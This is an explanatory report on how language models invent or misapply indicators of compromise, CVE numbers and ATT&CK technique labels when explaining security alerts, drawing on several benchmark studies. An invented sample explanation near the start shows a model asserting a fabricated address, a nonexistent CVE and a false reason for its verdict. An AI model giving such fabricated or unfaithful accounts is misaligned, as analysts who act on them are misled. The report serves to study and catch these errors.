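# Fabricated Details in Language-Model Explanations of Security Alerts

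## What an alert explanation says and how it can be wrong

An alert explanation is the text that a language model produces when someone asks it why a security alert fired or what a suspicious file does. It usually comes with a verdict, which is the label, such as malicious or benign, that the model gives the alert or file. Alerts come from detectors, programs that watch computers and networks for activity that matches a rule or departs from the usual pattern. In larger organizations, a team of analysts called a security operations center (SOC) decides which alerts need a response. Because much of that work is reading records, a SOC may give a language model the evidence (the logs, network records, program code or other material behind the alert) and ask for a verdict with reasons.

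Analysts act on the reasons in an explanation as well as on the verdict. They may add an address it mentions to a blocklist, or make a whole department reset its passwords because it says some were stolen, so a wrong explanation can do harm even when the verdict is correct. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 18 practitioners in a related field, who turn the traces of attacks into reports that other defenders can use. Only 3 named language models among their main ways of analyzing logs, and 16 questioned whether AI could filter raw logs reliably. The sample is small, and writing threat reports is slower work than sorting alerts, but both jobs start from the same kind of evidence.

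### The terms that fill an explanation

An indicator of compromise (IOC) is a concrete trace of an attack, such as an IP address, a domain name, a file path, a Windows registry key or a file hash (a fingerprint computed from a file's contents). *Indicators of Compromise* (Paine et al., 2023), an Internet Engineering Task Force document, explains that defenders load these traces into firewalls and other security products, which log, block or raise an alert when the same value turns up again. Some indicators stay useful longer than others, because an attacker can get a new hash immediately by recompiling a program, while moving to a new address takes more effort. A wrong indicator can harm more than its first reader. As Vasan and colleagues point out, a harmless value on a shared blocklist causes false detections in every organization that blocks it.

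A CVE number identifies a known software vulnerability in a public catalogue. The catalogue holds one record for each vulnerability, according to the CVE Program's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The program's *About CVE Records* explains that a numbering authority assigns the number and adds a description and references, and the program then posts the record. For example, CVE-2021-44228 is the number for Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java logging library. Each number consists of the prefix "CVE", a year and at least four more digits. Those last digits are arbitrary, so nobody can work them out from a description of the flaw.

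ATT&CK is a catalogue of attacker behavior that MITRE, an American non-profit research organization, has maintained since 2013. It has three levels, which MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* illustrates with the theft of login credentials. The tactic is the attacker's goal, here access to credentials. The technique is the method, dumping credentials from a machine, and the sub-technique is a more specific form of it, such as reading them from LSA Secrets, a protected Windows store. Each technique has a number, such as T1059, and a sub-technique adds a suffix, as in T1059.001.

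The catalogue also changes, usually twice a year. Version 20, current since October 13, 2026, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the part that covers company networks (MITRE, *Updates*, October 2026). In April, version 19 split the tactic Defense Evasion into two new ones, Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, April 2026). An explanation that names Defense Evasion was therefore right in March 2026 but out of date in May, so anyone who scores a model on ATT&CK labels has to choose one version first.

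When the question concerns a file, the evidence is often a sandbox report, a record of what a program did when run on an isolated, monitored machine. It lists the processes the program started, the files and registry keys it touched, and the connections it opened. Vasan and colleagues note that such a report can contain thousands of events, most of them ordinary system activity, and doesn't mark the ones that matter. Analysts can instead examine the program without running it. Malware authors rarely publish source code, so analysts use a decompiler, which reconstructs readable code from the machine instructions. Decompiled code usually lacks the original comments and most of the original names, so the reader, whether human or model, has to infer what each function is for.

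### An invented example

The following case is invented for illustration. At 03:12 a sensor on an office computer records that Microsoft Word has started PowerShell, the command-line and scripting environment that comes with Windows, with an encoded command. PowerShell then connects to 192.0.2.10, an address from a block reserved for use in documentation. The log holds nothing else. A detection rule for Office programs that start a command interpreter fires, and the SOC passes the log to a language model, which returns this:

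> This activity is malicious. Word launched PowerShell, which connected to 198.51.100.23. The document exploits CVE-2025-*nnnnn*. The activity corresponds to T1059.003 (PowerShell). The script then stole the user's saved passwords. The deciding sign was the execution time, 03:12, which is outside working hours.

(The letters stand in for five digits, so that the example does not point at a real vulnerability. Suppose that the catalogue has no record under the number.)

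The pattern is realistic. The PowerShell entry in MITRE's *Command and Scripting Interpreter* (2020) lists a group called OilRig that used a macro to run a PowerShell command, and several other groups that ran encoded commands. The verdict in the example is also reasonable, but the explanation is wrong in five places, which need different checks.

| Claim in the explanation | What a check finds | Fault | Test |
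|---|---|---|---|
| Connection to 198.51.100.23 | The evidence contains only 192.0.2.10 | Fabricated | Search of the evidence for the exact value |
| CVE-2025-*nnnnn* | The catalogue has no such record | Fabricated | Catalogue lookup |
| T1059.003 (PowerShell) | The number belongs to the Windows Command Shell; PowerShell is T1059.001 | Misapplied | Judgment of fit |
| Theft of saved passwords | No logged event shows it | Unsupported | Comparison of the claim with the evidence |
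| The time decided the verdict | The verdict stays the same without the time | Unfaithful | Experiment on the model |

### Four faults and how to test for them

A detail is fabricated if it is an identifier that does not exist, or a value that the explanation presents as observed but that appears nowhere in the evidence. A short program can check whether a CVE number exists by looking it up in the catalogue. A very recent number can be genuine and still be missing, because a numbering authority assigns it before the public record appears.

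A catalogue can't show whether the explanation gives the correct address, because 198.51.100.23 is a valid address. The checker has to search the evidence for it. Searching the raw log is not enough here, because PowerShell accepts commands in Base64, an encoding that turns text into an unreadable string, and an address could be inside that string. In the example, suppose the only address in the decoded command is 192.0.2.10.

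An identifier can pass the lookup and still be wrong. If the model had written CVE-2021-44228, the catalogue would have returned a record, but nothing in the log involves a Java logging library. That number would be misapplied, meaning that it is real but doesn't fit the case. The technique number in the example is also misapplied. MITRE's *Command and Scripting Interpreter* (2020) lists the Windows Command Shell as T1059.003 and PowerShell as T1059.001. A program could detect this error because the number and the name disagree. If the model had written "T1059.003 (Windows Command Shell)", they would have matched, and only someone who knew what the log showed could have caught the error.

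Even then, the answer depends on the details of the attack. MITRE lists malware called JCry that uses the command shell to launch PowerShell, and both technique numbers fit an attack of that kind. In *CyberThreat-Eval*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a test set from the daily work of threat analysts at a large technology company. They could easily identify the right answers for indicators, which are concrete values such as hashes and addresses, but experts had to read each article to decide which techniques it described.

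The claim of password theft is different because it might be true. MITRE records that the Sandworm group used PowerShell scripts to run a credential-harvesting tool in memory during the 2016 attack on Ukraine's electric grid, so theft is a reasonable guess about what such a script does next. But the log contains a process start and a connection, and neither shows a program reading a password, so the claim is unsupported. A checker can find such claims by looking for a record that supports each statement. A missing record does not prove the claim false, because the sensor may not log that kind of activity.

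The categories partly overlap. A fabricated address is also unsupported, but the narrower term is useful because an exact search can show whether the address was fabricated. Technique numbers are harder to check. If the model had added the ATT&CK technique number for credential dumping to its story about the passwords, the number would have matched the behavior in the story, but that behavior would still have been unsupported. A checker who compared the number only with the model's own description would have passed it.

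The last sentence of the explanation gives the correct start time for PowerShell, 03:12. It also contains the claim that this time decided the model's verdict, which no log or catalogue can confirm. An explanation is faithful when it names the evidence that determined the verdict. Suppose the analyst deletes the time from the log and asks again, and the verdict is still "malicious". She then restores the time, deletes the record that Word started PowerShell, and gets "benign". If repeated runs give the same results, the link to Word determined the verdict and the explanation was unfaithful. Formal tests of faithfulness refine this idea.

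An explanation can also be faithful but inaccurate. If the model had based its verdict on the time alone, the same sentence would have been faithful, and the SOC would have learned from it that its model treats night work as an attack.

### Why a model can write a number that it never looked up

A language model writes by prediction. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), the software around it picks a token from those probabilities, and the cycle repeats. The probabilities come from training on a very large body of text, which includes security reports, so after "exploits CVE-2025-" a run of digits is far more likely than anything else. A famous flaw such as Log4Shell appears next to its number in many documents, so the correct digits will probably be much more likely than any others. For an obscure flaw, or a document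 that exploits no flaw at all, no particular digits are much more likely than the rest. The model can still produce some, and they will look just like an assigned number. The CVE Program's *CVE ID Syntax Change (Archived)*, for example, prints correctly formatted IDs such as CVE-2014-7654321 and warns that some of its examples had not yet been assigned. The prediction step doesn't include checking the CVE catalogue. A model can check it only if someone has connected the model to a search tool and the model uses it.

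The model also produces the other details in the example by prediction. It usually copies an address from the log correctly, but it has no separate step that compares the copy with the original. Published accounts of encoded PowerShell often go on to describe credential theft, so a sentence about stolen passwords is a likely continuation whether or not this log supports it.

### Precision, recall and F1

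Studies of these errors mostly report three figures. Precision is the share of reported items that are right. Recall is the share of right items that the model reports. Either is easy to maximize alone: a simple rule in the experiments of Vasan and colleagues listed every file, key and address in a set of sandbox reports as an indicator, which gave it perfect recall and a precision of 0.09. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is high only when both are high:

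F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Vasan and colleagues also gave three models 45 sandbox reports and asked which ATT&CK techniques the evidence demonstrated. Two analysts had labeled the reports independently and settled their disagreements, which left 254 correct answers. Claude Opus 4.8 named 388 techniques, of which 227 were on the analysts' list and 161 were not. It missed the other 27 on the list.

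- Precision: 227 / 388 = 0.59
- Recall: 227 / 254 = 0.89
- F1: 2 × 0.59 × 0.89 / (0.59 + 0.89) = 0.71

GLM 5.2, a model with openly available weights, reached almost the same F1 as Claude Opus 4.8, 0.72, but with a different mix of errors. It named 186 techniques correctly and 74 incorrectly, and missed 68, for a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.73. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the analyst more than twice as many wrong techniques, a difference the F1 scores don't show. Precision is the first figure to check for false statements in explanations, and readers can't work it out from F1 alone.

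Precision does not show which kind of error a model made, though. A wrong technique counts as one error whether its number does not exist, belongs to some other behavior, or describes something the program never did. Vasan and colleagues attributed the errors in their experiment to judgment, because the models had learned the techniques but asserted them where the report contained no evidence for them. Precision also does not measure whether a model's stated reason is faithful, because the analysts' labels record only what the malware did, not how the model reached its answer.

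## Invented indicators of compromise and CVE numbers

A model can take an address, a file hash or a CVE number from the evidence, either by copying it or by decoding it if it is disguised. It can also recall the value from training or make up one that resembles values in its training data. In the Word document example, the log contained the address 192.0.2.10, but the explanation had 198.51.100.23.

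A model that takes an indicator or CVE number from the evidence can copy it incorrectly or pick the wrong one, such as the address of a harmless update server in the same log. If it relies on training instead, it can write a value that doesn't exist or a real one that belongs to another incident.

Indicators of compromise should always come from the evidence, because a hash or an address matters only if the attacker used it. CVE numbers, however, rarely appear in the evidence, because a log records what programs did and usually doesn't identify the flaw unless the detection rule that fired names it. When a model includes a CVE number in an explanation, the number therefore usually comes from the model's training data.

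### Addresses hidden in program code

Copying a value is harder when someone has hidden it. Morales, Pastrana and Tapiador (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation*, inserted an IP address into 336 harmless JavaScript programs and made 13 versions of each. One version left the address in plain text. Four disguised the address or the code around it without encryption. The other eight encrypted the address but left the key and decryption routine in the program, so a capable reader could still recover it.

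Morales and colleagues asked five models whether each program contained an IP address. The models had to answer yes, no or don't know and, if yes, give the address.

All five models found the plain-text address every time. Four of them also answered yes for nearly all the programs in the four lightly disguised versions, while Cohere's Command-R7B found fewer addresses as the disguise got heavier and none in the hardest version. When the address was encrypted, the models almost never answered yes, even though the key was in the code.

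| Model | Answered yes | Wrong value, share of yes answers | Wrong value, share of all queries | "Don't know" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 38.5% | 0.3% | 0.11% | 94 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | 38.6% | 0.6% | 0.23% | 37 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 38.5% | 12.3% | 4.8% | 0 |
| Grok-2 (xAI) | 35% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Command-R7B (Cohere) | 22.8% | 0% | 0% | 625 |

Morales and colleagues report the hallucination rate as a share of all queries (4,323 to 4,362 per model), including those for which the model gave no address. Analysts act only on the addresses a model gives, so the share of those addresses that are wrong is a better guide for them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, that share was about one in eight.

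Every program in the benchmark contained an address, so the results don't show how often a model invents one when there is none to find. That case is common in alert work, where an analyst may ask which server a suspicious file contacts when it doesn't contact any.

Of the 225 wrong answers that Morales and colleagues list, 206 were the same IP address, 192.168.17.101. It belongs to a range reserved for private networks, so many organizations have a machine at that address. An analyst who searched her network for it might find an unrelated device, such as a printer.

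Morales and colleagues offer two explanations for the wrong addresses. A model that can't read a hidden address may give a typical one from its training, or it may partly decode the hidden value and produce something close to the true address. The totals for Gemini 1.5 Pro fit the second explanation better. It answered yes 38.5% of the time, which is almost exactly five thirteenths, the share of versions without encryption, and it reportedly answered yes to all of those and to hardly any others. Most of its wrong addresses must then have come from programs in which simple decoding would have revealed the right one. That would put its error rate on the four lightly disguised versions near 15%.

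This is an inference from the totals, and the paper's breakdown by version is not fully consistent. One passage reports that Grok-2 had complete success on encrypted addresses, which is impossible given its overall figures. The paper also doesn't report whether the inserted address varied between programs. If it was always the same, one repeated error would explain why the same wrong value appeared 206 times.

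A model that decodes Base64 without running a program predicts the text instead of calculating it, so it can easily get a character wrong. For example, the address 192.0.2.10 is MTkyLjAuMi4xMA== in Base64, and changing the lowercase i to a y gives 192.0.3.10. The wrong address looks like any other, and it is fabricated even though the model started from the right string.

Of the remaining 19 wrong answers, twelve were other addresses or address ranges, including 198.51.100.1, which comes from a block reserved for documentation. Two were the web domains of Wikipedia and a university department. Morales and colleagues trace these domains to training data, but the programs came from a public collection of textbook algorithms, and a comment in the code could have contained the same links. Four were phrases such as "N/A" and "Encrypted data", which count as hallucinations in the benchmark but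 would not mislead anyone.

In the last case, a model returned an encoded string where an IP address should have been. It had apparently recognized that the string hid something but failed to decode it. The string came from the program and was not invented, so the answer would pass a search of the evidence but fail a check that it has the form of an IP address.

All five models are from the 2024 generation, and Morales and colleagues acknowledge that newer versions have since replaced several of them. The required answer format also did not let the models work through a decryption step by step. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of the kinds of error to expect than of how often current models make them.

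### Indicators chosen from a sandbox report

A sandbox report shows most of its values in plain text, and the difficulty is choosing among them. Vasan and colleagues tested this in September 2026 on the same reports they used for ATT&CK techniques. They ran 49 malware samples from different families in a security vendor's sandbox and used only reports smaller than 700 KB, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. They tuned their prompts on four of the reports and tested the models on the other 45.

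Two analysts labeled the indicators the same way as the techniques, starting from the vendor's automatic annotations. They ended up with 1,472 indicators, about 33 per report: files, registry keys, network entries and mutexes (named locks that malware often sets so that only one copy runs at a time).

Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 each read every report three times. An item counted as part of a model's answer only if it appeared in at least two of the three runs. Vasan and colleagues compared the models with the rule that lists everything in a report and with one that lists only what the malware created or modified.

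| Approach | Right | Wrong | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: everything recorded | 1,472 | 15,019 | 0 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Rule: created or modified | 1,472 | 2,115 | 0 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 365 | 105 | 1,107 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 363 | 145 | 1,109 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| GLM 5.2 | 461 | 451 | 1,011 | 0.51 | 0.31 |

Take the row for Claude Opus 4.8. It listed 365 right and 105 wrong items, 470 in all.

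- Precision: 365 / 470 = 0.78
- Recall: 365 / 1,472 = 0.25

For an average report, this means a list of about ten indicators, eight of them correct, with about 25 others missing. GLM 5.2 found more of the labeled indicators, but nearly half of the 912 items it listed were wrong.

A comparison by F1 would favor the rule for created or modified items, which scores 0.58 against 0.37 to 0.39 for the three models because it misses nothing. Vasan and colleagues report precision instead, because a wrong indicator can end up on shared blocklists, while a missed one means one lost chance of detection. An explanation of a single alert also needn't list every trace, so the models' low recall does less harm there than their wrong items.

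The models seem to have judged values by their appearance. According to Vasan and colleagues, the models reported items that looked malicious and left out ordinary-looking ones, such as paths in legitimate software's folders that the malware had changed. Average precision was highest for files, at 0.80. It was about 0.67 across all kinds of indicator, so it must have been lower for registry keys, mutexes and network entries taken together.

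### Were the wrong indicators invented?

Some of the 105 wrong items from Claude Opus 4.8 may be fabricated, meaning the sandbox never recorded them. Others may be real entries in the report that come from normal Windows activity, which the model mistook for traces of the malware. The table counts both kinds as wrong.

Vasan and colleagues describe the wrong items as benign values from the reports. Most probably are, because each report contains hundreds of harmless entries for every ten or so items that a model returns. But the paper doesn't give the number of wrong items that were absent from the reports, so some may have been invented. Every labeled indicator appears in its report, so only the wrong items could be invented, and invented values therefore make up at most 22% of the list from Claude Opus 4.8 and 49% of the list from GLM 5.2.

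The true shares are probably much lower. Requiring an item to appear in two runs removes any value that a model makes up once and then replaces with a different one. It would not remove a recurring invention, like the private address from Gemini 1.5 Pro. An analyst who runs a model only once may therefore see errors that these results leave out. A text search for each wrong item in its own report would give the true shares, and Vasan and colleagues plan to publish the models' outputs.

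Searching the evidence immediately exposes an invented value, but it doesn't reveal when the model has called a harmless Windows file malicious, because that file is in the report. To catch that error, someone has to know or find out what the file does.

### Indicators taken from published articles

The choice is easier when the input is a written article about an attack rather than a log, because a human author has already made it. *CyberThreat-Eval*, a test set that Chen and colleagues built from analysts' daily work, uses such articles to test models on three stages of that work. A model first decides which of 488 articles deserve attention. Starting from 55 articles, it then searches the web for more material on the same incidents. Finally, it drafts the parts of a threat report, including the indicators, for which the test set has 1,310 correct answers.

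Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o, o3-mini, and versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini that they had trained further on the company's own security data. The further-trained GPT-4o had the highest indicator precision, at 0.88, followed by o3-mini at 0.85, GPT-4o at 0.82 and the further-trained GPT-4o-mini at 0.69. The published results don't include recall for indicators, so a model could have reached its precision by listing only the obvious ones.

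Three of these four older models were more precise than any of the 2026 models were on sandbox reports, most likely because the inputs differed. An article about an attack mentions an address because its author considered it important, whereas a sandbox records everything. The two studies also labeled and counted indicators differently, so their figures cannot be used to measure how much the input affected precision.

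In one error from this test, a model took a commit ID, which identifies a saved version of a program's source code, and presented it as a SHA-1 file hash. The two look alike because both are usually strings of 40 hexadecimal digits. Chen and colleagues call the result a hallucinated indicator, but that is a loose use of the word, since the model copied a real string from the article and mislabeled it. An analyst who searched her computers for a file with that hash would find nothing and might conclude that they were clean.

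Chen and colleagues also built a system that checks a model's output against outside databases, and they say it raised indicator precision by 26 percentage points. Their table shows gains of only 1.9 to 5.3 points. The gain for GPT-4o was 2.6 points, so the 26 may be a misplaced decimal point.

### CVE numbers recalled from training

The usual problem with CVE numbers is that the model has nothing to copy. In *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*, Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues (2025) tested what ChatGPT does in that situation. They randomly selected 100 real numbers from GitHub's database of security advisories, which are notices that tell users about a flaw. They used a script to generate 100 more in the right format and discarded any that were in the US National Vulnerability Database. They then gave ChatGPT each number and asked for an advisory with a title, affected product,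 severity, weakness type, publication date and description.

ChatGPT produced credible advisories for 97 of the 100 fake CVE numbers and 96 of the 100 real ones. "Credible" meant only that a reader might believe the text. An advisory failed if, for example, its publication year contradicted the year in the CVE number.

For the real CVE numbers, Abdullah and colleagues compared ChatGPT's descriptions with the originals. They judged 95 to be totally different, 3 quite different, 2 somewhat different and none similar. ChatGPT wrote believable advisories at almost the same rate whether the number was real or not, and nearly all of those for real numbers described the wrong flaw.

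The instructions may have encouraged this by telling ChatGPT to fill in the labeled fields and write nothing else, which left no obvious place to mark a number as unrecognized. But when Abdullah and colleagues asked directly whether each fake number was real or fake, ChatGPT did not label any of them fake.

ChatGPT did much better in the other direction. When given the text of a real advisory and asked for its CVE number, it was right in 94 of 100 cases. One possible reason is that a description contains far more information than a number, which reveals little more than a year. The description gives the product, its versions and how the flaw works, and those words may have appeared next to the number in the training data.

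ChatGPT may simply have copied the 94 CVE numbers it got right, since the advisories in the data set include the number as a field and Abdullah and colleagues do not state that they removed it before this test. Even if they did remove it, ChatGPT achieved this result when given genuine advisories. The six errors may include real CVE numbers as well as nonexistent ones, because any answer that did not match completely counted as wrong.

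Two further tests more closely resemble an alert explanation, where a model may describe a flaw and then attach a CVE number to the description. In one, Abdullah and colleagues gave ChatGPT the advisories it had written for real CVE numbers and asked which number each belonged to. It returned the original number once in 100 tries.

ChatGPT also supplied CVE numbers for the advisories for the fake numbers, even though they described flaws it had made up. Ten of the 100 numbers it supplied existed in the database. Looking them up there would catch the 90 fabricated numbers but miss the ten real ones that ChatGPT had misapplied.

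The study tested only ChatGPT, and one person made all the credibility and similarity judgments. It ran between April and June 2024, and OpenAI has since replaced the models behind ChatGPT several times, so the exact percentages are out of date. The more useful finding is that how believable an advisory looked had no connection to whether its CVE number existed. Only newer tests can show whether newer models behave the same way.

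### Vulnerabilities newer than the training data

*HalluCVE* (2026) tests five models on 1,000 CVE records from 2022 to 2026. Some of the vulnerabilities became public before a model's training data ended and others afterwards. A model cannot have learned about the later ones in training, so when asked about one, it should admit ignorance or look it up.

On vulnerabilities newer than their training data, the models made up details in up to 100% of cases, often with high confidence. That figure is the worst result, so other models may have done better. Still, the finding agrees with the ChatGPT study that models tend to answer rather than refuse when given an unfamiliar CVE number.

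*HalluCVE* also gives each model a score, the Hallucination Index, and the averages run from 0.480 to 0.820. The benchmark draws on four signals:

- whether the model's text follows logically from the reference text, as judged by a program trained for such comparisons
- whether the facts match in their wording
- what an LLM judge concludes
- how far the answers of the different models diverge

An index value of 0.820 does not mean that 82% of the answers were false. Some of the signals can also penalize a correct answer. Two answers can state the same facts in different words, and a model that is right when the other four are wrong will diverge from them. The result for newer vulnerabilities is easier to interpret than the index, because the model could not have known those answers without looking them up.

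In the sandbox study, Vasan and colleagues had the 2026 models name indicators and techniques but not vulnerabilities, so the study does not measure whether those models invent CVE numbers. They list CVE numbers among the additions that future tests should make.

### CVE numbers chosen from long reports

Supplying a document that contains the right number doesn't remove the problem entirely. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral on 350 complete threat reports averaging 3,009 words. The models had to extract the hacking group's name, the start date of its campaign, the CVE numbers of the flaws it exploited and the way it got in.

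Overall precision, which covers more than CVE numbers, was 0.76. Earlier studies that Mezzi and colleagues cite reported between 0.83 and 0.89, but their inputs were roughly 20 to 100 words long. They also used different data and models, so input length may not explain the whole difference.

Mezzi and colleagues give a plausible reason why length should matter. A full report on one campaign often mentions what the same group did on other occasions, or which other groups used the same method. If a model attributes a CVE number from such a passage to the campaign, neither a catalogue lookup nor a search of the report would reveal the mistake, because the number is real and appears in the text. The same problem can arise with alert evidence if the model retrieves background articles about a malware family and mixes their details with those of the current case.

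Mezzi and colleagues also warn that a model may extract different CVE numbers from the same report when asked twice, so an organization's choice of what to patch could depend on which answer it got. They calculated the models' confidence from the probabilities assigned to their tokens and found that the models were overconfident, which made confidence an unreliable way to separate good answers from bad. Showing the models worked examples or training them further helped only partly. These results are from early 2025, and later models may handle long reports better.

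### Numbers that exist for flaws that don't

The CVE catalogue itself can contain false records. ThreatCluster's *AI-Generated Fake CVEs Mislead SQLite Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), a summary by a site that collects security news, describes six records published on July 27, 2026 for supposed flaws in SQLite, a widely used database engine. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had given them severity scores from 7.5 to 9.8 out of 10. The security company JFrog then tested the claims and found that none of the flaws existed. The functions and line numbers in the reports were made up, and MITRE rejected all six records four days after publication.

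During those four days, a model that looked up one of the numbers would have found an official record with a high severity score and could have repeated its contents accurately. The security company Truesec warns that the flood of vulnerability reports written by language models may make CVE records and severity scores less reliable for deciding what to patch first.

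## Assigning ATT&CK tactics and techniques to alerts, logs and sandbox reports

A model can copy an address or a file hash from the evidence, but it usually has to infer an ATT&CK label, because logs record events and a label is a judgment about what those events mean. Some alerts come with a label from the detection rule, but whoever labeled the rule had to make the same judgment.

### From events to a tactic

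The judgment has five steps, and an answer can go wrong at each. A language model may write a number without working through the steps, but they help to locate its mistakes. The table applies them to the log from the Word document example.

| Step | Correct result | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Pick out the relevant events | Word starts PowerShell, which connects to 192.0.2.10 | Overlooking that Word started PowerShell |
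| Name the behavior | A document runs commands | Adding the theft of passwords |
| Choose the technique | PowerShell, a form of Command and Scripting Interpreter | Choosing Windows Command Shell |
| Write its number | T1059.001 | T1059.099, which doesn't exist, or T1059.003, which belongs to the Windows Command Shell |
| Infer the tactic | Execution | Credential Access |

Human analysts make similar mistakes. In *Rule-ATT&CK Mapper (RAM)*, Wudali, Kravchik and colleagues (2025) cite three that CISA warns against: settling on a technique before there is enough evidence, overlooking techniques that the evidence only implies, and confusing two techniques after misreading their definitions.

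The invented log has only two events, but in a real log an attack can be hard to find among routine activity. Lupinacci, Blefari and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK*, ran 347 small simulated attacks on Linux and recorded the activity of the kernel, the core of the operating system. The recordings averaged more than 62,000 lines. They asked gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, for the five most likely techniques in each recording.

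When the model received the raw lines, 57% of the recordings were too long for its 32,000-token limit, and it returned nothing for those. Its list included the right technique in 16% of all tests. This rose to 67% when Lupinacci and colleagues reduced each recording to a diagram of which process started which and what commands each one ran. Length was probably not the only obstacle, because the list included the right technique for only 38% of the raw recordings that did fit.

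A mistake in identifying the behavior carries through to the later steps, so a model that has invented a password theft can still assign it the ATT&CK technique that matches password theft.

Related techniques are easy to confuse because they can leave almost the same traces. Lupinacci and colleagues give the example of Ingress Tool Transfer (T1105), in which an attacker brings a file into the network, and Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol (T1048), in which data leaves it. An attacker can use the same command-line program for both, so telling them apart depends on knowing the direction of the transfer. In the Word example, the connection to 192.0.2.10 could have been a download, an upload or neither, because the log doesn't record what passed over it.

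A model can choose the right technique and still write the wrong number or name. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model gave T1556.004 the name "Bypass User Account Control", which means getting around the Windows prompt for administrator approval. T1556.004 is actually Network Device Authentication, a way of tampering with the login check on devices such as routers. An analyst who followed the name would examine Windows computers instead of routers. Chen and colleagues give the same number in their correct answer, so a program that compared only numbers would have marked the model right.

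Lupinacci and colleagues saw mismatched technique numbers and names in every model they tested. To fix this, they put the full list of numbers and names in the prompt. Across seven open-weight models, the share of tests with the right technique among the five candidates rose by an average of 6.4 percentage points, and by 7.7 points when the sub-technique had to match. Some apparent misjudgments were therefore probably errors in recalling numbers, although the list may also have led the models to suggest techniques they would otherwise have left out.

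A program can look up which tactics a technique serves, but a technique may serve more than one. An attacker can create a scheduled task to run a program once, which is Execution, or to restart it after every reboot, which is Persistence. A wrong technique can lead to a wrong tactic. Ingress Tool Transfer serves Command and Control, so a model that mislabels it as T1048, an Exfiltration technique, reports an incoming file as stolen data.

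### Techniques that the sandbox report does not show

In the technique experiment on the 45 sandbox reports, Vasan and colleagues also tested Sigma, a public library of detection rules that already have ATT&CK labels. The shares in the last two columns are calculated from their counts.

| Approach | Right | Wrong | Missed | F1 | Wrong, share of techniques named | Wrong, if the sub-technique must match |
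|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma rules | 37 | 160 | 217 | 0.16 | 81.2% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 227 | 161 | 27 | 0.71 | 41.5% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 102 | 53 | 0.72 | 33.7% | 39.1% |
| GLM 5.2 | 186 | 74 | 68 | 0.72 | 28.5% | 34.3% |

Claude Opus 4.8 named between eight and nine techniques per report on average, of which three or four were wrong. GLM 5.2 named about six, with one or two wrong. Requiring the right sub-technique lowered F1 only slightly, to 0.66 or 0.67, so a model that found the right technique usually found the right sub-technique too.

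Sigma did badly even though it has rules for 61 of the 62 techniques in the labels. Almost half of the applicable rules look for suspicious program launches and command lines, and malware that calls the operating system directly produces few of either. The rules are also written for Windows event logs, so Vasan and colleagues had to convert the sandbox reports first. Sigma might do better on actual event logs, and its score is weak evidence of how the models compare with a good conventional system.

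For ten techniques, every model failed to identify the technique in some reports that showed it and wrongly identified it in others. This supports the view that the models can recall the ATT&CK catalogue but make errors when matching evidence to it.

Masquerading (T1036), for example, means making something malicious look legitimate, perhaps by giving malware the name of a Windows program. The analysts found it in 21 reports. Vasan and colleagues say that all three models missed it, but they don't say how often each did. Claude Opus 4.8 can hardly have missed it all 21 times, because it had only 27 misses in total, spread over at least ten techniques.

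The same models also overlooked ordinary-looking file paths when they picked out indicators, which may explain the result. A disguised file is meant to look ordinary, so to recognize it a model has to connect its name with other evidence, such as which program created the file and what the file did afterwards.

Some techniques in the "wrong" column may be right, because the analysts could have overlooked something. But the analysts worked independently, so oversights probably don't account for most of Claude Opus 4.8's 161 errors.

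### Techniques attached to the wrong program

An explanation can list the right techniques but attribute them to the wrong program. Vasan and colleagues tested this on four intrusions they had replayed in a laboratory network. They gave each model an analyst's findings, which already listed the software, techniques, indicators and steps of the attack. The model had to convert these findings into STIX, a standard format security products use to exchange threat information.

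All three models produced files that a standard STIX program could read, and the files included every supplied technique and indicator. Each model also correctly classified 19 of 21 pieces of software as either malware or a legitimate tool that the attacker had misused.

The errors were in the links, such as those connecting a program to a technique or a file hash to the program it identifies. GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 found all 38 correct links, but GPT-5.5 produced 67 links and GLM 5.2 produced 73, so 43% and 48% of their links were wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 produced 48 links, of which 34 were correct, for an error rate of 29%. Some of the wrong links connected a program to a technique that the attacker had carried out with a different program, or assigned one hash to several programs.

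The order of the models is reversed from the technique experiment, where Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest share of wrong answers and GLM 5.2 the lowest. Four intrusions are too few to rank models, but a model that is cautious about naming techniques evidently doesn't always take the same care when connecting them to programs.

These mistakes can mislead an analyst who is deciding what to remove. If an explanation links credential dumping to a harmless administration tool, she may delete the tool and leave the malware running. A catalogue lookup wouldn't catch the error. Vasan and colleagues suggest requiring each link to include the finding it is based on.

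### Five candidates from a kernel log

Lupinacci and colleagues recorded simulated attacks from Atomic Red Team, a public library in which each test demonstrates one ATT&CK technique. They hid the technique numbers that appeared in the commands and gave each model the condensed diagram. An answer counted as a hit if the right technique was among the model's five candidates.

The best open-weight result was 66.6%, from gpt-oss-120b when it also received the most relevant technique descriptions from ATT&CK. Claude Sonnet 5, a cloud model, reached 90.9%. On tests with a labeled sub-technique, their hit rates for an exact match were 46.3% and 74.8%, respectively. Lupinacci and colleagues included Claude only for comparison because they consider real kernel logs too sensitive to send to an outside company.

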